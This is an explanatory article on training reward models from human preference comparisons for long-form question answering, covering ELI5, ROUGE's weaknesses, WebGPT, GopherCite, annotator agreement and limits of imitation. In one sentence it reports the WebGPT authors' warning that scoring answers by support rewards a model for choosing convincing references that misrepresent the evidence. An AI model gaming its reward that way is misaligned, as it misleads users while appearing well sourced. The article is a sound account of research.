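# Learning reward models from human preference comparisons for long-form question answering

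## Why long answers are scored by a learned model

Long-form question answering is the task of answering questions that need a paragraph or more, rather than a name or a date. Language models perform this task. They are programs that learn to predict the next word from a very large body of text, and they write by predicting one word after another. Training a language model to write good answers requires some way to tell good answers from bad ones, and no answer key exists. A common solution is to use human judgment instead. People read two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns from many such picks to give any answer a numerical score. Developers then use the score to choose among answers or to train the language model.

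In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) review earlier definitions of long-form question answering, find them inconsistent and propose their own. They define a long-form question as one that expresses a single well-defined need for information and requires a detailed answer of several sentences that explains, reasons or describes a process. They exclude requests for personal advice, bundles of loosely related questions, creative writing and anything that a single fact would settle. The definition still leaves some room for disagreement. When five annotators sorted 100 questions using an early version, their agreement was 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.55 with a refined definition and harder questions.

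Such questions are hard to grade against an answer key. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired specialists to compare pairs of answers, including two about why people go bald on top of the head but keep hair at the sides. A GPT-3 model from OpenAI wrote that the follicles on top are more sensitive to a hormone, DHT, and that the sides get less sun. A Reddit user began by saying that the skull and the muscles around it grow in puberty, which tightens a band of tissue across the top of the head. Both answers are sensible but incomplete, and they have little in common beyond the hormone. The specialist chose the model's answer because it gave more than one cause, and remarked that both had left out genetics. A grader who used either answer as the key would have little basis for marking the other.

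### The ELI5 questions

Most early work on the task uses one dataset, *ELI5*. Fan, Jernite and colleagues (2019) built it from 272,000 questions on the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where users ask for explanations that a small child could follow. They kept a question only if it and at least one of its answers had at least two more upvotes than downvotes, and they used the answer with the most votes as the reference. These answers average 131 words, against about three in SQuAD, a standard set of short-answer questions. Almost 45% of the questions ask "why" and another 27% ask "how". One user asked why stale Oreos go soft while stale bread goes hard. The reply explains that the biscuit is drier than the air and absorbs moisture, while the bread is moister than the air and loses it. In 63% of the threads at least one other answer passed the vote threshold, so the dataset often contains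 more than one good answer to the same question.

Fan and colleagues tried to keep ELI5's test questions distinct from its training questions by comparing their wording, but Reddit users ask the same thing in different words. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, had crowdworkers check 300 validation questions and found that at least 81% had a paraphrase in the training set. A system can therefore do well on ELI5 by recalling an old answer. Researchers still use the dataset. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025), for example, draws 10,444 training questions and 1,056 test questions from it. The questions do fit the task. When Jahan and colleagues ran their automatic filter over a version of ELI5, it classed 19,224 of the 20,048 questions on which it was fully confident as long-form.

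### Counting shared words

To compare systems without paying readers each time, Fan and colleagues borrowed ROUGE, a family of measures from research on summaries. ROUGE counts the words that a machine's text shares with a human reference. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has L words, the reference m words and the machine's answer n words, then L/m is the share of the reference that the answer covers and L/n is the share of the answer that matches. The harmonic mean of the two simplifies to

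ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n),

which researchers usually multiply by 100.

If the reference is "stale bread loses moisture to the air", the false answer "stale bread gains moisture from the air" shares five words with it, in the same order. Both sentences have seven words, so the false answer scores 2 × 5 / 14, or 71 out of 100. The correct answer "An old loaf dries out because water escapes" scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference.

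Such accidents don't always average out over long answers and thousands of questions. Fan and colleagues found ROUGE useful for ranking closely related systems, but in their data it could disagree sharply with human raters when the systems were of different kinds. Their two language models scored 20.5 and 23.1 on ROUGE-L, while a system that copied sentences from web pages scored 17.5. Yet human raters judged the language model they evaluated worse than each alternative, including the copying system, in at least 91% of comparisons.

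Krishna and colleagues tested the measure more harshly. Their system, which retrieved Wikipedia passages and wrote answers from them, had reached the top of a public ELI5 leaderboard, and they wanted to know how meaningful its score was. They scored two kinds of text that don't answer the question: the question itself pasted five times, and an answer picked at random from the training set. For comparison, they used two earlier systems that also write from retrieved passages, RAG and BART + DPR. They also scored human answers against other human answers to the same question. Each question had about twelve human answers on average. When a question had several references, they used the score for the best match.

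| Text scored | ROUGE-L, validation set | ROUGE-L, test set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random answer from the training set | 16.2 | 15.5 |
| Question pasted five times | 20.0 | 16.9 |
| RAG | 16.1 | 14.1 |
| BART + DPR | 18.5 | 17.4 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 | 23.2 |
| Longest human answer | 21.2 | not available |
| Best-matching human answer | 26.2 | not available |

On the validation set the pasted question beat both earlier systems, and on the test set it still beat RAG. The new system also outscored the longest human answer, by 24.4 to 21.2. Krishna and colleagues showed volunteers those two answers side by side, without saying which was which. The volunteers preferred the human answer in 68% of 203 judgments and the machine's in 14%, and the rest were ties. Afterwards they said that both answers were often fluent and similar in style, but that one eventually went off topic.

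The pasted question scores well because a good answer tends to repeat the question's key terms. A random answer lacks those terms, but it is written in the forum's style and uses the connecting words that any two English paragraphs share. For a question about shielding electronics from solar flares, a random answer about fast and slow lanes scored 19.4, while a human answer explaining how to seal a metal container scored 18.6.

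Length also affects the score. An answer of 18 words can match at most 18 words of a 130-word reference, so it can score no higher than 36/148, or about 24 out of 100, however good it is. When Krishna and colleagues cut their system's answers to the first tenth, the average score fell from 24.4 to 17.4. Repeating the shortened text until it reached the original length raised the average only to 18.2, so padding alone does not explain the system's lead.

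The human scores in the table probably understate how much good answers can overlap, because Reddit users read the existing replies and may try to add something different. This does not affect the volunteers' judgment, which directly contradicts the ranking.

ROUGE also matches human judgments less often as systems improve. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) measured how often ROUGE picked the same summary as a human judge. The two matched about 57% of the time on summaries from ordinary models, but only about 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance, on summaries from a model already improved with human feedback. These summaries were under 50 words or so, and good summaries of that length vary less than good explanations, so they are easier to score with ROUGE than ELI5 answers. Xu and colleagues tested twelve automatic measures on long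 answers and found none that reliably matched human judgments of overall quality.

### A score learned from choices

That leaves human readers, but training can require more judgments than people can provide. This problem is clearest in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a system tries something, receives a number (the reward) for how well it did, and adjusts itself to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The system being trained, called the policy, may need thousands of hours of practice, and nobody can pay a person to watch all of it.

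In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) worked around this for video games and simulated robots. They showed a person two clips of the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network learned to predict these choices by assigning rewards to behaviour, and the policy trained on the predicted rewards. The person saw less than 1% of what the policy did. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, a skill with no obvious reward formula. The researchers asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. They acknowledged that learning from human rankings was an older idea, but they reduced the human effort enough to make it practical for large neural networks.

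Saving human comparison time matters more for long answers because each comparison takes longer. Contractors in those experiments needed three to five seconds per pair of clips, while Krishna and colleagues' volunteers reported taking about two minutes per pair of answers.

Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to text, building on earlier experiments of the same kind. They started with a language model fine-tuned on summaries of Reddit posts. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples of the task. They then collected nearly 65,000 human comparisons between summaries, trained a reward model on them, and used reinforcement learning to train the language model to write summaries that scored higher. Judges preferred the resulting summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned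 to imitate references. The researchers listed question answering among the tasks the method could be applied to next.

Two systems soon applied preference learning to long-form question answering. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web through a text-only browser and write an answer from the passages it had quoted. They trained it mainly on ELI5 questions, using human comparisons and records of people doing the same task. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model that reads pages from Google Search and supports its answer with a word-for-word quotation from one of them. GopherCite passes the user's question to the search engine unchanged, whereas WebGPT writes its own queries.

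### One question through the chain

WebGPT's training begins with demonstrations, in which a person researches and answers a question while the software records every step. For a question about how to train the neighbourhood crows to bring gifts, the demonstrator searches for the topic, opens a page, and marks a passage that describes crows and their relatives as the only animals known to give presents to humans. After collecting enough passages, the demonstrator writes an answer from them. Nakano and colleagues gathered about 6,000 such records and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The model needed this step to learn which commands the browser accepts.

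The fine-tuned model can now attempt the question itself. It chooses each word partly at random, in proportion to the probabilities it predicts, so two attempts give different answers. Suppose one answer advises leaving food in the same spot every day and cites a page that describes someone doing so, while the other is a lively account of how clever crows are but doesn't explain how to train them. An annotator reads both answers and their references and marks the first as better, though they could also have chosen a tie. WebGPT's developers collected around 21,500 of these comparisons.

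The reward model starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, changed to output a single score instead of predicting the next word. Training adjusts it until the answers people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. A wider gap between two scores means a more confident prediction that people would choose the higher-scoring answer. The reward model can then score answers no one has read, including answers to questions the annotators never saw.

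The score can be used in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes several answers to the crow question (4, 16 or 64 in WebGPT), the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The policy does not change, but answering each question takes many times as much computation. Reinforcement learning does the extra computation beforehand. The policy writes answers to thousands of practice questions, the reward model scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable, so a single attempt at the crow question should be better.

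A policy that has changed in this way also writes answers unlike those in the original comparisons, which is a reason to collect new ratings from annotators. Menick and colleagues had people rate the newest model's answers, added the ratings to the training data and trained again. They did this four times on short-answer questions and then twice more on ELI5.

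## What a comparison between two answers measures

A comparison records an annotator's judgment of which of two answers to the same question is better, or that they tie. It doesn't record how good either answer is. An annotator who prefers the crow answer about leaving food in the same spot produces the same data whether they think it is excellent or think both answers are poor and this one is slightly better.

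An absolute rating places a single answer on a scale. Nakano and colleagues used one as a fallback in part of their evaluation: contractors who saw only one answer rated it from "very bad" to "very good", where "very bad" meant worse than having no answer. Ratings do give a level, but people use scales differently. Suppose each rating is the quality u that an annotator sees in an answer plus that annotator's habitual leniency b. A generous and a strict annotator then rate the same answer differently even if they think equally well of it. When one annotator compares two answers, the leniency cancels:

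(u₁ + b) − (u₂ + b) = u₁ − u₂.

Raters can differ a lot in how lenient they are. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to messages about mental health. Some gave consistently higher ratings than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale.

People also compare more consistently than they rate. Christiano and colleagues found this with video clips, and the psychologist Louis Thurstone had observed it in 1927. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers judged legal documents that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. Comparisons reached 0.669 on a measure of how often single judgments recovered the intended order, while scores against a list of criteria reached 0.542. The comparisons took less than half the time. This is only indirect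 evidence against overall ratings, because scoring against a list of criteria differs from giving one overall rating.

A correctness label marks an answer, or one claim in it, as true or false. A comparison can't replace that label, because an annotator may be picking the less wrong of two false answers or choosing between two true ones. Some researchers recover part of the missing information by letting annotators vote that both answers are bad. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where researchers compare AI answers about the scientific literature, and 587 of its 20,832 votes were for "both bad".

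A written critique gives the annotator's reasons, which a comparison leaves out. Two biologists working for Xu and colleagues compared the same two answers about how a sperm comes to carry an X or a Y chromosome. Their comparisons are identical because they preferred the same answer, but their reasons differed. One thought both answers contained nearly identical information and liked the example in the preferred answer. The other thought the rejected answer lacked detail and failed to distinguish between men and women.

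### WebGPT's seven steps

Nakano and colleagues wanted their comparisons to be as unambiguous as possible, so they gave contractors a set procedure:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or should not get an answer. A flag ends the task.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate the trustworthiness of the references that the answer relies on.
4. Mark how well supported each claim in the answer is, and how relevant it is to the question.
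5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the second answer.
6. Compare the answers on the amount of unsupported and irrelevant information, on the usefulness of the information at each level of support, and on coherence.
7. Weigh everything up and compare the answers on overall usefulness.

Each comparison had five options, from "A much better" through "Equally good" to "B much better". For step 7, the developers told contractors to use their best judgment but to consider five criteria in rough order of priority. The most important was whether an answer contained unsupported information, followed by whether it answered the core question, whether it offered other helpful information, and whether it was coherent and free of citation errors. Irrelevant information came last, although contractors could give it more weight in extreme cases.

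The developers trained the reward model only on the verdict from step 7, and they treated "much better" and "better" as the same label. They also tried training the model to predict some of the other annotations, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy. For most of the project, contractors had to complete the full procedure in only 10% of tasks. In the rest, they could skip everything except the final verdict. Towards the end, the developers made the ratings for unsupported information and coherence compulsory in every task. A typical WebGPT comparison is therefore an overall opinion from someone who was told to put support first but may not have checked each claim.

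These opinions came from a fairly small group of 56 contractors, most of whom had at least an undergraduate degree. The five most active supplied about half of the project's data.

### GopherCite's three questions

Menick and colleagues used a shorter procedure. Raters saw two answers, each next to the quotation meant to support it. They judged whether each answer was plausible and whether its quotation supported it, and said which answer they preferred.

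A plausible answer is a reasonable reply to the question in a conversation. A supported answer comes with enough evidence to convince the rater, without further information, that the whole answer is true. Raters were instructed not to use a search engine and to assume that Wikipedia was always right. If they knew that an answer was false, they had to mark it as unsupported.

An answer can be plausible without being supported by its quotation, or supported without being plausible. When asked for a West Yorkshire town on the River Aire with a rugby league team, GopherCite answered "Castleford" and quoted a sentence saying that Castleford is home to a rugby league team. Raters found this plausible but unsupported, presumably because the quotation mentions neither the county nor the river. When asked whether Tor websites get free domains, GopherCite replied that they use pseudo-domain names ending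 in ".onion", and quoted a page that said so. Raters marked this as supported but not plausible, since it doesn't really answer the question.

If only one answer passed both checks, raters had to prefer it. Otherwise they chose for themselves, with some guidance to favour answers that were helpful, quick to read and fluent. They could also declare a tie between two good answers or two bad ones, or say that they were unsure, and they had to justify each choice in at least seven words. Menick and colleagues trained their reward model to predict which answer raters preferred. Unlike WebGPT's developers, they also trained it to predict whether an answer was both plausible and supported.

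The researchers also selected their raters strictly. In the first round, 100 people judged 20 pairs of answers that the researchers had already judged. To join the pool, a rater had to match the researchers at least 85% of the time, excluding ties, on plausibility, on support and on preference. Of the 100, 24 passed. Three more rounds brought the pool to 113 people, and all the training data came from these raters.

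The 85% threshold describes raters whom the researchers chose for sharing their judgment, so it doesn't measure how much people in general agree about answers. The screening pairs in the first round came from Natural Questions, a dataset of mostly short factual questions. This kind of screening removes careless raters, but also careful ones who weigh the criteria differently.

### Why annotators judged support instead of truth

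Both teams wanted accurate answers, but they asked annotators whether the evidence supported an answer. Nakano and colleagues reasoned that claims in long answers can be technical, subjective or vague, so judging their truth would require difficult independent research. Comparing a claim with a quoted passage is easier, and so is writing clear instructions for the task. Clear instructions should make annotators agree more often, which makes each comparison more useful for training. WebGPT's contractors could count a claim as supported if a reliable reference backed it up or if it was common knowledge.

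In one evaluation, WebGPT's developers did ask contractors to consider whether answers were true. They removed the references from WebGPT's answers and hired new contractors to compare them with Reddit users' answers, using a search engine to check doubtful claims. The developers considered the results less meaningful than those from the full procedure, partly because checking facts without references often takes expertise.

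Later evidence fits their reasoning about agreement. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), pairs of annotators judged whether passages supported statements and whether statements in AI answers were factually correct. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.757 on support and 0.512 on factual correctness. The researchers counted partial support as support, which may have raised the first figure, but the gap is large. They suggest that clinicians' background knowledge and experience affect their judgments of fact.

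People can disagree even on narrow questions about a text. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), experts judged whether an answer stated a particular claim, and their agreement was only 0.53 on the same kind of scale, below the minimum the researchers had set in advance.

An answer can be well supported by its references and still be false. Nakano and colleagues warned that judging answers by their support rewards a model for picking references that annotators will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

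### How often annotators agree

WebGPT's developers judged about 100 pairs of answers themselves and gave the same pairs to all their contractors. Contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the developers 74% of the time. When one person declared a tie and the other preferred one answer, the developers counted it as half an agreement.

How good is 73%? Suppose two annotators each declare a tie with probability t and otherwise pick a side at random. They both tie with probability t², which counts in full. Exactly one of them ties with probability 2t(1 − t), which counts half. Neither ties with probability (1 − t)², and then they match half the time. Their expected agreement is

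t² + t(1 − t) + (1 − t)²/2 = (1 + t²)/2.

About 26% of the 17,598 WebGPT comparisons that Xu and colleagues later analysed were ties. At that tie rate, guessing would produce about 53% agreement, so the contractors' 73% agreement is roughly two-fifths of the way from guessing to perfect agreement.

The figure for the researchers, who wrote the instructions, was similar. If contractors had disagreed mostly because some of them misunderstood the instructions, one might expect the researchers' figure to show more agreement. The similarity suggests that many of the pairs were hard to judge.

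### What experts look for

WebGPT's contractors were educated but did not specialize in the subjects they judged. Xu and colleagues hired 13 people with at least a bachelor's degree in one of seven fields and collected 260 judgments on 140 pairs of answers, 20 pairs in each field. About half of the pairs contained an answer from a GPT-3 model and a highly upvoted Reddit answer. The rest contained a highly upvoted Reddit answer and one with fewer votes. The experts had to choose the better answer, say whether the choice was difficult, and explain their choice in a paragraph.

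The table shows their choices and, for fields with more than one expert, their agreement as measured by Fleiss' kappa. A kappa of 0 again means the agreement expected by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Field | Experts | Preferred the model's answer to the human one | Preferred the human answer with more votes | Fleiss' kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | 3 | 53.3% | 76.7% | 0.52 |
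| Physics | 2 | 65% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Chemistry | 1 | 50% | 70% | one expert |
| Economics | 2 | 90% | 60% | 0.40 |
| Law | 1 | 90% | 60% | one expert |
| Technology | 1 | 60% | 40% | one expert |
| History | 3 | 24.4% | 80% | 0.65 |
| Average | | 61.8% | 62.4% | |

With only 20 pairs per field, the differences between fields are imprecise. The historians may have agreed most because their choices were easier, since in their pairs of one human and one model answer, the human answers averaged 356 words and the model's about 85. Across the fields with several experts, two experts chose the same answer about 80% of the time. That is higher than the 73% for WebGPT, but the experts judged different answers from those in WebGPT and could not declare ties.

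Xu and colleagues then read 50 of the experts' explanations and 50 from WebGPT's contractors, and noted which qualities each one mentioned and which decided the choice. Experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 explanations and contractors in 20. Completeness decided 12 of the experts' choices and 6 of the contractors'. Contractors were much more likely to base their choice on conciseness or specific detail, which are easier to judge without knowing the subject. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups.

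Some of this gap probably comes from the set-up. The two groups judged different questions. The experts' form asked them to point out factual errors and any part of the question that an answer had missed, and their explanations averaged 174 words. WebGPT's contractors could skip the explanation, and those who wrote one averaged 46 words. A longer explanation written from a list of prompts will naturally mention more qualities. This problem affects the figures for deciding factors less, but the difference between 12 and 6 is too small to support a strong conclusion.

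The explanations also show why experts disagree. Two physicists judged answers to the question of how a speaker can vibrate at several frequencies at once. One rejected an answer that compared sound to ocean waves, because ocean waves are transverse and sound waves are longitudinal. The other preferred that answer because the comparison made it easier to understand. Both had a valid point, but they disagreed about how much accuracy to give up for clarity. Xu and colleagues argue that such disagreement does not mean that one of the experts failed at the task.

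### Experts and newer systems

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have measured how often experts agree about longer answers from stronger models, with mixed results. Agreement was highest in SciArena, where Zhao and colleagues gave each of 400 comparisons to a second researcher with a closely matching background. The two researchers agreed 82% of the time overall, from 78% in the humanities and social sciences to 87% in healthcare. Researchers who judged the same pair again at least two weeks later repeated their verdict 94% of the time, so most of the disagreement between researchers reflects stable differences in preference.

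In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, close to WebGPT's figure, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Kappa was higher for questions about law and regulation (0.503) than for questions about the arts (0.348).

Agreement was lowest in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), where experts ranked long research reports and agreed on only 55.0% of pairs. The figure is low partly because they counted a tie against a non-tie as a full disagreement. They say that giving half credit in such cases raises it to 82.9%, but that can't be right as described, because half credit for all of the remaining 45% would give only 77.5%. The figure is also low because several of the six systems they tested were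 close in quality. Agreement rose substantially when they kept only a strong, a middling and a weak system, so an agreement rate depends on the answers as well as the judges.

Even so, the experts wanted different things. When Hwang and colleagues also had them rate separate qualities, one expert's preferences mostly followed relevance and coverage, while another's gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims. Jafari and colleagues found a sharper division among their psychiatrists, whose ratings agreed poorly overall and least on suicide and self-harm. In interviews, the psychiatrists explained their ratings through different clinical approaches, centred on safety, on keeping the person engaged, or on cultural background. Asking them to compare responses instead would have cancelled out their differences in leniency, but it would not have made a psychiatrist who puts safety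 first choose the same response as one who puts engagement first.

### A short supported answer against a complete one

The choice of procedure and judge can change which answer is preferred. Suppose an annotator compares two answers to the question about why people go bald on top. The short answer says that follicles on top of the head are more sensitive to the hormone DHT, and it quotes a page that says so. The complete answer makes the same point, adds that this sensitivity is inherited, explains how the follicles shrink, and gives a source for each of these claims. It also says, without a source, that hair at the sides gets less sun.

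A WebGPT contractor who follows the criteria strictly in order picks the short answer, because only the complete one contains unsupported information, and its extra explanation doesn't count until the third criterion. But the order was rough and contractors could use their own judgment, so another might decide that one unsupported sentence matters less than a much better explanation. A third might treat the claim about the sun as common knowledge and find nothing unsupported in the complete answer.

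GopherCite's rules give raters less discretion. The evidence must support the whole answer, so raters must prefer a short answer that is fully supported to a more complete one that is only partly supported. GopherCite quotes only one page per answer, so each extra claim added a risk of failing, and the rule probably favoured brief answers as a result.

A specialist would first ask whether the claim about the sun is true. If she thinks it is, or that it does little harm, she will prefer the complete answer because it covers the inherited cause that the short one leaves out. If she thinks it is false, she may reject the whole answer. Xu and colleagues' specialist counted the claim about the sun in the model's favour. Another of their experts marked down an answer about blood clots partly because its writer had implied that blood thinners dissolve them.

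## What demonstrations teach and where they stop

Annotators can compare two answers only once a model has written them. WebGPT's developers therefore used demonstrations to train a model to search, read and answer before they collected comparisons, which would not have been useful otherwise. Demonstrations show the model how to answer a question, which it can't learn directly from a comparison that only records which of two finished answers is better.

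A demonstration contains far more detail than a comparison. It shows which words to search for, which passage to quote and how to phrase the answer. But it doesn't show how good the result is, or what a worse attempt would look like. Demonstrating also takes more skill than comparing, since a person can often pick the better of two explanations without being able to write either.

### WebGPT's browser

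At each step WebGPT receives a block of text with the question, the passages it has quoted so far, its past actions, part of the current web page and the number of actions it has left. It must reply with one command.

| Command | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| Search, with a query | Sends the query to Bing and shows the results |
| Click, with a link number | Opens the linked page |
| Find in page, with some text | Jumps to the next place where the text occurs |
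| Quote, with some text | Saves the passage as a reference if it occurs on the page |
| Scroll, Top, Back | Moves around the page or returns to the previous one |
| End: Answer | Stops browsing and starts the answer |
| End: Nonsense or End: Controversial | Stops without an answer |

The model has no memory of earlier steps beyond what this text contains. Any output that isn't a valid command does nothing but still uses up one of the model's 100 actions. When browsing ends, the model writes an answer from the question and its saved quotations. The browser blocks any page that shares a run of ten words with the question or the reference answer, to keep the model from finding the original Reddit thread.

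Demonstrators used a graphical version of the same browser, with essentially the same information and actions. Nakano and colleagues recorded 6,209 sessions, averaging about 15 minutes each. ELI5 supplied 5,711 of the questions, and the rest included trivia, school science and requests to fact-check an answer.

Training breaks each session into separate steps. If s is the text that the model would see at one step and a is the command that the demonstrator chose, the model assigns that command a probability π(a | s). Training adjusts the model to reduce the sum, over all recorded steps, of

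−log π(a | s).

A step adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gave the demonstrator's command a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if the probability was 0.9. Writing the answer also counts as a step. The formula counts everything the demonstrator did as correct, so the model learns a pointless click in the same way as a well-chosen search.

GPT-3 could already read and summarize a passage, but without demonstrations of the browser's commands, it would have produced mostly invalid actions and finished few or no answers. Reinforcement learning would then have had almost no successful attempts to make more likely.

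### GopherCite's examples

GopherCite also had to learn a special format for presenting an answer with its quotation. Menick and colleagues considered human demonstrations expensive, so they prompted Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model, with a few examples and had it write tens of thousands of candidate answers. Raters judged the candidates, and the researchers kept about 5,000 good ones for training. Because the model wrote these answers, they aren't demonstrations in the strict sense.

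The researchers first tried using a template to turn the existing answers in Natural Questions into the new format. Models trained on those examples performed poorly and produced little variety.

Prompting probably suited GopherCite better than it would have suited WebGPT, because one answer with one quotation is much simpler than a browsing session. Menick and colleagues noted that prompting had only recently become practical, as language models improved.

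They fine-tuned Gopher on the selected answers for 60 steps of 128 examples each. They kept training short so that the model would stay close to the original and keep its general abilities and the variety of its answers. Variety is useful later because best-of-n selection can't help if all n answers are the same. Even this brief training taught the model to produce exact quotes about 75% of the time on new material, without any software forcing it to.

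The quality of the fine-tuned model's answers improved less clearly. On 121 ELI5 questions, raters judged 36.4% of its first answers both plausible and supported. Without fine-tuning, Gopher reached 20.7% when the researchers prompted it to use the same format and forced its quotations to be exact, but 42.1% when they let it answer freely and then used ROUGE to find a matching passage. With so few questions, the difference between 36.4% and 42.1% could be due to chance, but fine-tuning on good examples clearly hadn't put the model far ahead of a well-designed prompt.

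### Is there a ceiling?

Nakano and colleagues thought that demonstrations alone were unlikely to take a model far beyond human performance. Their argument has three steps:

1. Imitation trains a model to match its demonstrators. A perfect imitator would answer each question as a randomly chosen demonstrator might.
2. A perfect imitator wins half of its comparisons with demonstrators. Its answers vary in the same way as theirs, so either side is equally likely to win, and each tie counts as half a win.
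3. To win more than half, a model therefore needs some other signal, such as human comparisons.

They applied this argument to their best model, which used a reward model to choose among its answers. Its answers were preferred to the demonstrators' in 56% of comparisons, which they took to suggest that human feedback was essential.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved a related limit. Suppose k demonstrators each supply an equal share of the data on the same kinds of question, and their answers have average qualities R₁ to Rₖ. The average quality of a perfect imitator's answers is then

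(R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k,

which can't exceed the quality of the best demonstrator. If the demonstrators differ in skill, the imitator does worse than the best of them.

Both versions assume that the model reproduces the demonstrators' behaviour exactly, including their mistakes. Nakano and colleagues conceded that a model might win more than half of its comparisons by being less erratic than the people it imitates. Lowering a setting called temperature can make the model less erratic. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses each option with the probability it has learned. At a lower temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, which favours the most likely options.

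Suppose that demonstrators open the most useful of five search results 60% of the time, and each of the other four 10% of the time. A perfect imitator also opens the best result 60% of the time. At a temperature of 0.8, which WebGPT's developers used in their evaluations, the figure rises to

0.6^1.25 / (0.6^1.25 + 4 × 0.1^1.25) ≈ 70%.

As the sampling temperature approaches zero, the probability that the model gives its most likely answer approaches 100%. The model then acts on a majority vote of the demonstrators, which can be right more often than any one of them.

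Zhang and colleagues showed this effect in chess. They trained models to predict the next move in games between human players rated below a cap. With a cap of 1000 or 1300, the models played at a level of about 1500 when the temperature was near zero. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. The researchers attribute such failures to a lack of diversity in the data, because a vote removes errors only when players make different ones.

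In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with invented facts. They simulated 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. A model trained on the experts' writing answered over 80% of the questions correctly when it always chose the likeliest answer. When it sampled at a temperature of 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

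Abreu and colleagues point out that real people often share misconceptions, which a vote preserves. They describe two other ways an imitator can surpass its sources. If experts write mostly about what they know, the model can learn each subject mainly from people who understand it. It may also combine facts from different experts to answer a question that none of them could answer alone.

A model trained on demonstrations can therefore outperform its demonstrators, but errors that most of them share seriously limit it. If they usually stop searching at the first convincing page, stopping there becomes the model's most likely command, and a lower temperature makes it stop there more often. Imitation doesn't teach it that a longer search would have produced a better answer. WebGPT's demonstrators may have shared such habits, since they worked from the same instructions and a few of them supplied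 much of the data.

Nakano and colleagues also found that tuning the imitation model's temperature and number of passes through the demonstrations was enough to close much of the gap they had first seen between it and the model trained with reinforcement learning. A comparison with a badly tuned imitation model would have exaggerated the benefit of learning from preferences.

But they chose those settings using human evaluations and reward model scores, so the tuned model had already benefited from people's judgments. The model that best predicted new demonstrations was also usually not the one whose answers scored highest, because the reward model's scores usually kept improving with further training.

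### Learning from stronger models

Deep research systems search repeatedly and write long reports with citations. Many from 2025 and 2026 begin by learning from sessions that another language model has produced. This model, called the teacher, is often stronger than the one learning from it. *Search More, Think Less* (2026), for example, describes a system that learned long-form research from GPT-5, which the researchers chose for its ability to combine material into long answers.

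Developers usually filter the sessions before training on them. For *AREX* (2026), they removed sessions in which the teacher guessed the answer, ignored what it had found or failed to revise a wrong hypothesis. For *SearchSwarm* (2026), they removed duplicate searches and any citations to sources that don't exist. They also paired a strong model with a weaker assistant in some sessions and kept only the strong model's part, because the strong model checked results more carefully when its assistant was unreliable. Meituan's *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes saving the teacher's plans, searches, cited sections and editing decisions, so that a model can learn each stage of the work.

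*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gives some of the clearest evidence on what this kind of imitation achieves. The team collected about 16,000 sessions, mostly from GPT-5, and trained Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model, on them. Roughly 10,000 of the sessions answered long-form questions. The researchers discarded sessions with faulty formatting and sessions that gave a wrong answer to a short question with a known answer.

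Language models then graded the systems on four long-form tests, using rubrics (lists of criteria). Qwen3-8B averaged 31.9 with search tools but no further training. Imitation raised this to 53.9, and reinforcement learning raised it to 65.6. GPT-5, Qwen3-8B's main teacher, averaged 51.3 with the same search tools, slightly below the small model's score after imitation alone. GPT-5's average may be too high, because the main results give it 50.3 on one test where its four component scores average about 30. Using the lower figure would reduce its overall average to about 46 and widen the small model's lead.

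A small model trained to imitate GPT-5 outscored it on a test about scientific literature, and about nine-tenths of its lead came from more accurate and more complete citations. Filtering may have contributed, because it removed sessions in which GPT-5 had formatted its citations incorrectly. When developers keep only the better sessions, a perfect imitator matches the average of those sessions, which is higher than the teacher's usual standard. Filtering thus provides the extra signal that, under the ceiling argument, a model needs to surpass its teacher.

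Newer models no longer need demonstrations to get started. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning without any imitation first, and it still improved greatly. But this model earned more reward during training and still finished worse than a version that had first imitated just 5% of the sessions, or about 800.

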